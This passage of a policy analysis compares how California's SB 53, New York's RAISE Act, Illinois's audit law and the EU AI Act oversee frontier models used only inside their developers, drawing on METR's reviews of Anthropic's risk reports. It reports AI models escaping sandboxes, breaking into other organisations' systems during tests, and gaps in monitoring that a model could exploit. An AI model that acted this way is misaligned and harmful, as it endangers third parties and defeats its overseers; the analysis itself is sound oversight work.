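| Recipient of summaries and incident reports | Cal OES | DFS office |
| Schedule for summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
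| Power to add reporting duties by rule | No general power | Yes |
| Passing summaries to the attorney general | No express provision | The office must consider it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Both laws could be vulnerable to federal action. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both likely targets.

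### When there is no assessment to summarise

The duty to send a summary applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not by itself require the developer to make one. A company that had made no assessment in the previous three months would have nothing to summarise.

The framework partly closes this gap. A large developer must describe how it assesses risk from internal use and then follow that process. If it commits in its framework to assessing a new model before employees start using it, skipping the assessment is a violation, so the company could not lawfully avoid the summary that way.

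But a developer could make a narrower promise in its framework. The law mentions decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. A framework might require an assessment only once 500 employees have access. Thirty researchers could then use a model for months, with permission to run code across the company's computers, before the developer had to assess anything. A few researchers with wide permissions can create more risk than hundreds of employees using a chatbot. The attorney general could argue that such a framework did not describe how the company manages internal risk, but the statute sets no minimum standard to cite. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would make the DFS office set minimum standards for frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill went to a Senate committee.

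SB 53 also does not require a developer to report that it has made no assessment. A developer must notify Cal OES if it chooses a longer schedule, but if a developer on the quarterly schedule sends nothing, Cal OES cannot tell from that alone whether it had nothing to send or broke the law. The DFS office could solve this in New York with a short rule requiring developers to confirm in writing when they have made no assessment.

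### When the summary is thin

California specifies what an incident report must contain and what a large developer must summarise when it releases a model, but not what the internal-use summary must contain. A developer need not name the model, say how many employees use it, describe its permissions or attach test results. It might write that it had assessed the risk from internal use under its framework and found it acceptable.

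No court has yet decided whether such a sentence would satisfy the law. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to send a "compliant document", and could argue that a bare conclusion does not summarise an assessment. The developer would answer that the legislature specified contents for other documents and chose not to here.

The ban on misleading statements helps more when a summary is detailed. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring stopped 40 attempts by a model to leave the sandbox but omits two that succeeded. That statement may be true and still mislead readers, so the company risks a penalty. A company that mentions no attempts has made fewer statements that anyone could prove misleading. The threat of a penalty therefore discourages half-truths, but it may also encourage lawyers to keep summaries short.

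Developers have reasons to write more detailed reports. A company may want officials to understand its work before an accident happens, or it may expect a thin report to lead to stricter laws. But these reasons are weakest for a company that has something to hide.

### What Cal OES can do with a summary

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send. It doesn't require the agency to review their internal-use summaries, though officials may well read them.

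An official who finds a summary unclear can call the company, but SB 53 does not oblige the company to answer. It also does not let Cal OES demand the full assessment, interview the people who made it or test the model. Singer and colleagues write that the approach they describe empowers public bodies to verify what companies claim, but it is incomplete because SB 53 gives Cal OES no way to verify an internal-use summary. They also acknowledge that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating and assessing models.

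In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on having independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. The resulting proposals, set out in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards set by the state and greater transparency about automated AI research. The proposals would not bind developers without new legislation.

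California also separates the agency that receives the information from the official who can sue. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version had the attorney general set up the system for incident reports, but the legislature later gave the task to Cal OES. The final law expressly allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other state agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The attorney general might therefore have to request a summary to find out that it was misleading. In New York, the DFS office may share summaries with other public bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate.

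### Subpoenas from the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and New York also have powers under older, more general laws, so calling these arrangements "disclosure-only" would be misleading. The most important power is the investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that an official can issue before filing a lawsuit.

In California, sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and possible violations of law. The attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice, can therefore require companies to answer written questions and can subpoena records and witnesses. If a recipient refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

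California's attorney general does not need evidence of wrongdoing to open an inquiry. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court compared this kind of inquiry to that of a grand jury, which may investigate on suspicion alone or to make sure that people are obeying the law. The official must have authority to investigate the subject, and the demand must be reasonably specific and relevant. Under that standard, the attorney general could ask a developer for the full assessment behind a summary just to check that the two agree.

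New York's attorney general has a similar but somewhat narrower power. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows her to sue businesses for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and to issue subpoenas while preparing such a case. New York's courts require her to show authority, relevance and some factual basis for the inquiry. That basis can fall far short of proof of a violation, and in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988) the state's highest court presumed that the attorney general was acting in good faith. A summary that contradicted a company's public account of an incident would probably be enough, though a general wish to check on the company might not be.

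California has already used a subpoena against a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, during an investigation that began with the attack on Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state had said that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Bonta could therefore demand information about an event that OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53.

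California's attorney general has two investigative powers that the AI Office lacks over models. He can make an engineer testify under oath about what a manager knew, and he can demand records from another business, such as the company that hosts the developer's computers. These powers could be especially useful where the danger comes from working practices, such as staff routinely ignoring a monitoring system's warnings.

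The AI Office is better placed than the states to test models. A state can subpoena the results of tests that the developer has already run, but a subpoena is not designed to give outside experts weeks of access to a working model. If the state sues, the rules of civil discovery let it ask to inspect and test the developer's electronic information. A judge might extend this to a model, but the developer would fight the request, and the dispute could outlast the model's internal use.

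Subpoenas are also a poor substitute for regular reporting. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI followed an attack that was already public, and he later sued the company over its cybersecurity incidents. The law may let him inquire without suspicion, but his office also enforces the state's consumer, environmental and civil rights laws, so it is unlikely to subpoena AI companies every few months without a reason. A good internal-use summary could provide a reason by revealing a problem, if Cal OES noticed it and told the attorney general.

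### The DFS office's powers of examination

The Department of Financial Services routinely examines banks and insurers, and it can inspect their records and question their managers. Its new AI office does not automatically have the same powers over AI developers, because those powers come from New York's banking and insurance laws. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and contains no right to inspect premises, issue subpoenas or test models.

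The department also has subpoena powers under the Financial Services Law, but these relate to the financial businesses and frauds it oversees. A developer subpoenaed about an unreleased model could argue that the department was using these powers for an unrelated purpose. The DFS office could refer the matter to the attorney general, whose general power is harder to challenge.

The office's rulemaking power might make up for some of this. The office could require developers to send full assessments instead of summaries, or to answer a standard set of questions every quarter. It probably could not give itself the right to enter a laboratory or run its own tests, because the law lets it add reporting and publication requirements but does not mention inspections.

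The original RAISE Act let New York's attorney general read a developer's safety protocol without redactions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amended law omits that right, which gave the state a direct route to the evidence. The DFS office may restore some of that access by requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which the law gives as an example of an additional requirement.

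### The summaries filed in 2026

A developer that made regular assessments and kept to California's quarterly schedule would have sent about three summaries by December 2026. There appears to be no public evidence of who has filed, what the summaries contained or whether Cal OES acted on them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page quotes the statutory duty and links to a secure portal for summaries and incident reports, but lists no filings.

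Because the summaries are confidential, the lack of evidence does not mean that developers are ignoring the law, but it does prevent outsiders from checking the central claim for the disclosure laws. Cal OES may have received detailed accounts of how companies use their strongest models, or only a few paragraphs copied from published frameworks.

Cal OES must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027, but these need not mention the summaries. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, may include any information the DFS office considers relevant to frontier model safety. The office could therefore report how many developers sent summaries and which risks they assessed, as long as it leaves out trade secrets and security details.

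## The case that neither arrangement suffices without standing outside access

Officials can read about a danger inside an AI company only after someone there has noticed it, recorded it and decided to describe it. California's internal-use summaries are based on the company's own assessments, and companies answer the AI Office from their own files. Critics of both arrangements argue that a danger the staff have overlooked or played down will stay hidden, even if the company answers every question honestly.

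The AI Office's power to test models is a partial exception, because its experts could find a weakness that the developer had missed. But officials would first have to pick the right model, and testing it would reveal little about how employees had been using it. The critics want independent people to have regular access to a company's models, records and staff before anyone suspects a problem. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who was about to join METR, warns that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public ever knowing.

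### Dangers that a company overlooks

Anthropic estimated how likely its models were to contribute to a catastrophe in risk reports published in February and August 2026. In August it revised part of its February assessment for the worse, after discovering that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

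The February assessment could have reached the wrong verdict without anyone lying. A summary of it would have passed the mistake on to Cal OES, probably without penalty, because California's ban on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The AI Office could have demanded records of the filters' settings, but only if an official had thought to ask about contractors. Anthropic eventually found the gap and published it, so self-reporting worked, but it took most of a year.

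Anthropic also missed an incident when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

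Anthropic, rather than METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it did so because it had to prepare material for an outside reader. A formal request from the AI Office for the same transcripts might have had a similar effect, but the Office would first have had to decide that they were worth requesting, whereas METR was already working with the company.

A company can also notice the right facts and conclude too much from them. In its February report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

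METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 reassured it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An official judging an unreleased model could not take reassurance from a lack of public reports, because the public would have had no chance to use the model.

### METR's October review

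The critics' best evidence is METR's review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report covers some unreleased models and describes how the company monitors internal use. Software examines records of the models' work afterwards, while sandboxes and other barriers are meant to stop dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

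In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained passages the public could not see. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

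The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion could therefore stop holding as the models improve, even if the company's precautions stay the same.

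Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It is reasonable to withhold such details, because a list of the gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, including a model. But readers of the public version, who could include officials, would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to include such examples in its internal-use summary.

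This evidence for standing access is weaker than it first appears, because the examples were in an internal report that already existed. The AI Office could have demanded the full report under Article 91 if the AI Act applied to the models, and California's attorney general could have subpoenaed it. Either authority would then have seen the same examples as METR.

### What one voluntary review can prove

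The October review shows that a detailed public report can give experts too favourable an impression of a company's monitoring. It does not show that Anthropic was using its models unsafely, and it could not have revealed a danger that Anthropic had failed to notice, because METR's reviewers saw only what the company had written down. An official reading a good answer to a request for information would be limited in much the same way.

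The review is also weak evidence about other developers. Anthropic volunteered for it, and a company with worse practices could decline. A company with a veto could also block a damning review, so published reviews may be more favourable than a random sample would be. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considered the August report candid provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, a condition that outside readers cannot check.

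When access is voluntary, the company can also change it from one review to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators had internal materials, written answers to their questions and interviews with staff. A year later, the October reviewers had one document. An inspector with a legal right of access could have insisted on interviews.

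### Proposals for audits and resident evaluators

Benton wants companies to disclose how quickly their models' capabilities are growing and how close they are to AI that can improve itself. He also calls for stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. Including near misses matters because the state laws mainly require reports of events that have already done harm, and an authority could learn a lot about future cases from a model that almost escaped its sandbox.

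In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of tying reviews to model releases. This would suit internal use much better, since a review tied to a release may come after staff have used the model for months, or never. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes ongoing assessment of the whole organisation. Auditors would have deep but secure access to information, and graded levels of assurance would show readers how thorough each audit was.

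In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

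Anthropic announced in mid-October that it had started giving METR this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees received it and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. But Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

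METR's longer study of automated research at Anthropic, published in November, gives some idea of what deeper access can achieve. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

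The study also found that Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public report, but considered a higher overall figure plausible in the private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Both statements could be true, but an official who read only the public one would have had less reason to look further.

The published study leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that the published case is incomplete. A public authority could detect a danger this way only if somebody gave it the full findings, so an evaluator who may not tell the authority about a danger cannot replace an inspector.

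Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision entirely. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor. This objection is hard to answer without a law, and Amodei's proposal would need one to bind unwilling companies.

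### Audit duties in state law

Lawmakers in California and New York considered compulsory audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed the duty before passing the bill. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), New York initially passed a requirement, similar to one Illinois has since adopted, for an independent third party to audit each large developer every year. The RAISE Act as amended contains no such duty, so the DFS office will receive developers' reports without an auditor's opinion.

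Illinois is now the only state to require these audits. Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), DLA Piper describes the law as closely resembling those of California and New York apart from the audits. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

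No audit has yet taken place under the Illinois act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Protections for employees who report dangers start a year earlier, so the state may receive employees' reports before any audit is done. A federal law could also override parts of the act. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

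The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed its own standards. If a developer promises to test every sandbox before staff use a new model, an auditor could ask for the test records, compare their dates with the date staff got access, and discover that a manager had skipped a test. Cal OES has no power to do this. But if the developer has promised nothing about the filters on its contractors' accounts, an auditor could find full compliance while the filters are off.

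Calvin alleges that Anthropic already has this problem because the compliance framework it uses alongside its main safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor would have very little to check about internal use, which is a good argument for combining audits with the minimum standards Benton wants.

A yearly audit could also come too late. Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use before its announcement could have fallen entirely between two audits. The auditor could still examine the records afterwards and find a bad practice before it affected the next model, but catching a danger in the current model would require something closer to resident evaluators.

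### Secrets, fees, experts and costs

Companies worry that outsiders will learn things worth stealing. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its arrangement with METR is one way to address this worry. The evaluators see a great deal, but they work on the company's own machines and publish only part of what they learn. An auditor reporting to an authority would not need to publish even that much. But any evaluator with an employee's access could leak or steal something, so a sensible arrangement would grant only the permissions needed for a particular question, which would exclude the ability to copy weights.

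In Illinois the developer chooses its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by taking no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for its November study. Gyges points to other ties, and METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties to a client might require an accountant to step aside.

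*Frontier AI Auditing* includes an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and on alternatives. For instance, a regulator could choose the auditor and recover the fee from the developer. New York already charges large developers for the costs of the DFS office, so it would not need a new way to collect the fee. The developer would no longer control the auditor's next contract, though friendships between their staff would remain.

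The shortage of experts is probably the hardest practical constraint. METR's November study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks to examine one subject at one company. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But there are few frontier developers. Placing six resident evaluators at each of five companies would take only 30 people, although people with the necessary skills are rare and the companies also want to hire them.

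AI can do some of the reading. In its wider search for break-ins, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, more than any team of auditors could have read. But auditors would have to check its work closely. In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, AI agents repeatedly left out evidence and made errors, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data (*Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026)).

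Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A developer with over $500 million in revenue would find half a year of one specialist's work a trivial expense and could afford a much larger audit. Engineers' time answering questions could cost more than the auditors do, especially if it delays a project. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work, according to Particle News.

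The trade groups have a point about standards. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a company monitors its AI models well enough, so two competent auditors could examine the same system and disagree. A simple pass could also mislead an official. METR's October reviewers accepted Anthropic's rating of "low" but found serious faults in the case for it. A certificate that recorded only the rating would have left out those faults, which an authority most needed to know about.

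## Whether the laws cover a model that has not been released

If a law does not cover a model, the authority enforcing that law cannot demand documents about the model, test it or fine its developer for using it carelessly. California's and New York's laws mention internal use, so whether they cover a model depends mainly on how much computing power went into it and how much money its developer makes. The AI Act doesn't state whether its rules on general-purpose models cover a model that only its developer's employees use. Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few provisions, which the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged.

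### The narrow reading of the AI Act

On the narrow reading, the Act covers a general-purpose model only once a company places it on the EU market. The argument begins with Article 2(1), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Parliament and the Council therefore had a term that covers internal use and did not apply it to general-purpose models.

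Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company that has trained a model but supplied it to nobody would therefore not yet be its provider, and would not yet have the duties that Articles 53 and 55 place on providers. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". In ordinary language, a company that only lets its own engineers use its software has not supplied it to a market.

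The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. At that stage, even the most capable model in the world could fall outside the definition, so it could not legally be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

Two further provisions exclude research from the Act as a whole. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model until the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company built, and put into service, only for scientific research, and this exclusion can last for a model's whole life.

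Lawyers quoted in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) argue that the research exemption puts the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems outside the scope of the EU AI Act, according to Constantin's account of the article.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. This exception fits better when a developer deliberately gives a model live internet access and watches how it deals with real software than when a model escapes from a simulation and reaches another company's servers. In the second case, the developer did not choose to test in real conditions.

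### The wide reading

Some of the Act's duties make little sense if they begin only at release. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10^25 computing operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. If a company could ignore both articles until release, much of their wording would have no effect, and courts generally avoid interpreting laws that way.

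The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, accepts that Article 2(8) excludes development work "as a general matter", but lists notification, documentation and risk assessment as duties that apply during development. The Commission expects its talks with providers to start early in that phase. However, it describes these duties as applying to models that the provider intends to place on the market. This is good evidence that the Act covers a model before its release, but much weaker evidence that it covers a model the company never intends to release.

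Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, offers a route that does not depend on a release:

1. To be useful inside a company, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions. Once it has them, it is part of an AI system.
2. A company that gives this system to its staff in the EU has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
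4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

On this argument, the Act would cover a model used in a coding assistant for employees in Dublin. Pistillo adds that excluding such a model would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

The wide reading depends mostly on the third step, which relies on a recital. Recitals explain a law's purpose, and the EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret unclear articles, but they cannot override an article. A company would reply that Article 3(63) clearly excludes a model used for research before it reaches the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, so the recital cannot treat it as a general-purpose AI model placed on the market. The recital may still support the wide reading, because it limits the exclusion to models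 used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If a court accepted that limit, a model that also answered employees' emails or reviewed the company's contracts would lose the exclusion.

Recital 97 also says that the duties do not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's questions and answers cite a third condition from the same recital, that the model must not have systemic risk. A frontier developer therefore could not rely on this exception for its strongest models, although it could still argue that they fall outside the Act for other reasons.

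### Research on a model and research with a model

Supporters of the wide reading also have to show that the research exclusions don't apply. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) protects work on a model before anyone puts it to use, and that internal deployment ends this protection just as a public release does. Engineers who test a new model's coding skill in a sandbox are doing research on it, but if they then have it write the training code for its successor, they are using it, and the research is on the successor.

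Article 2(6) does cover models that a company uses to do research, but recital 25 distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research, and the Act defines neither. Pistillo looks for the difference in the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while using a model to improve the company's training methods or use its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

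The analogy has limits, some of which Pistillo points out. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the recitals of the EU's data protection law count technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A discovery about how models learn may be good science and also go straight into the next product. But however scientific research is defined, a frontier developer would struggle to use Article 2(6), because the model must have been built for science alone and companies train frontier models to do almost everything.

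The wording of the exclusions also gives the wide reading some support. Both exclusions refer to models that a company has "put into service", although the Act defines that phrase only for systems. If internal use could never bring a model within the Act, there would be little reason to limit the research exemption to models that serve only science.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large initial training run. They count later development by the same company as part of the same model, whether before or after release, so the version that staff use in February and the version that customers get in April are normally one model.

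Pistillo points out that the guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Given recital 97, this presumably means processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights. Even so, the example shows that the Commission does not think placing a model on the market always requires a sale.

The guidelines do not bind companies or courts. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that prefers the narrow reading may therefore have to defend it in court.

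### What the Code of Practice requires before release

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. The duties in its chapters begin at different times. Under the transparency chapter, a company must have its documentation ready "when placing a general-purpose AI model on the market", so this duty would not apply to a model that was never placed on the market.

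The safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, applies much earlier. Signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The duties to track, document and report serious incidents also apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

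Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model. In the passages that Pistillo quotes, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and list the versions in use. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This information is useful for detecting automated AI research.

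The answers may come late or lack detail, though. Kwon and Casper found that the code requires detailed assessments of a model's capabilities only when a company releases it. For a model in internal use, high-level policy documents are enough. The company also decides which changes are significant enough to require a new assessment, and sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk. A voluntary code also cannot extend the Act's scope. If the narrow reading is right, a signatory that ignored the safety chapter for a model it never released would probably not have broken the law, even though it had broken its commitment to follow the code.

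### Who holds each reading

The Commission has acted as though it can ask about work that precedes a release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October 2026 that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the topics included whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. That question is largely about testing, but a company can answer it without accepting that the Act covers every model it is testing, and the Commission could justify asking it by pointing to models already on sale.

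*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that companies cannot assume keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. Pistillo largely agrees, but calls the matter an open question. Kwon and Casper find the boundary unclear and cite scholars who warn that firms could avoid the Act by presenting ordinary commercial work as research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that the EU maintains its rules already give regulators the tools they need, while legal experts question how far the powers extend.

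Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a position between the two, concluding that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act but that a developer might not have to report a future incident. Andrš notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubts that the EU's reporting rules cover that model. If coverage depends on which models take part, a very similar attack by unreleased models alone could fall outside the rules.

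### A model that the company later releases in the EU

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to employees in February and starts selling it in the EU in April. On the wide reading, the developer should have notified the Commission during training, and the AI Office could ask in February what the model can access and who is monitoring it. On the narrow reading, the AI Office has to wait until April. It could then ask about February, because the provider's documentation has to cover training and testing.

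The two readings therefore differ mainly on timing in this case. Timing matters for detection before release, because by April a poorly guarded model may already have done its damage. The wide reading is more convincing here, since the duty to notify the Commission during training is in the Act itself and does not depend on a recital.

The result could depend on where a developer releases a model and to whom. Launching in the United States some months before Europe would, on the narrow reading, also delay the AI Office's powers. A developer might also release a model to only a few organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If even one of them received it in the EU for business purposes, the developer may have placed it on the market, because the Act does not require the supply to be public or paid for.

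### A research model that helps to build a released one

Now suppose the company keeps one model for its researchers, who use it to write training code and design experiments for a second model that the company sells. Article 55 covers risks from the product's development, including the risk that the research model could corrupt the product's training data or safety tests. Even on a fairly narrow reading of the Act, the AI Office could therefore ask, when examining the product, what the research model did, which permissions it had and who checked its work.

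The AI Office can evaluate only general-purpose AI models, so to test the research model it would have to show that the model is one in its own right. If the research model is an early version of the product, or the same model without its refusals, the guidelines would normally treat the two as one model, and the Act would cover both once the product was released. If the company trained it separately, the AI Office would have to argue that it serves a process "essential" for providing the product. The company could answer that its engineers would have built the same product without the model, only more slowly, but this becomes less believable as AI does more of the research.

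### A model that the company never releases

On the narrow reading, the AI Act never covers a model that stays inside the company permanently, which matters more if such models become common. The Axios report of November 2026 on unreleased models also described a debate among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. If either company kept its best model internal, it would face less supervision under the narrow reading than if it released the model.

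The wide reading has a gap, because Pistillo's route requires the company to use the system "in the Union". A developer might therefore keep a model out of the AI Office's reach by restricting it to staff in San Francisco. The Act does apply to AI systems abroad when someone uses their output in the EU, for example when engineers in Dublin run code that a system in California wrote. But that provision concerns systems rather than models. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market only once the company has put the system into service, which for its own use again means use in the EU. Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

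However, a developer would have to give up a lot to keep an unreleased model beyond the AI Office's powers. Such a model is most valuable to the developer if it improves the products the developer sells, and the AI Office could then ask about the model through those products. The models most likely to escape those powers altogether are those whose work never reaches an EU product and those of companies that sell nothing in the EU.

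### Computing power and revenue in the state laws

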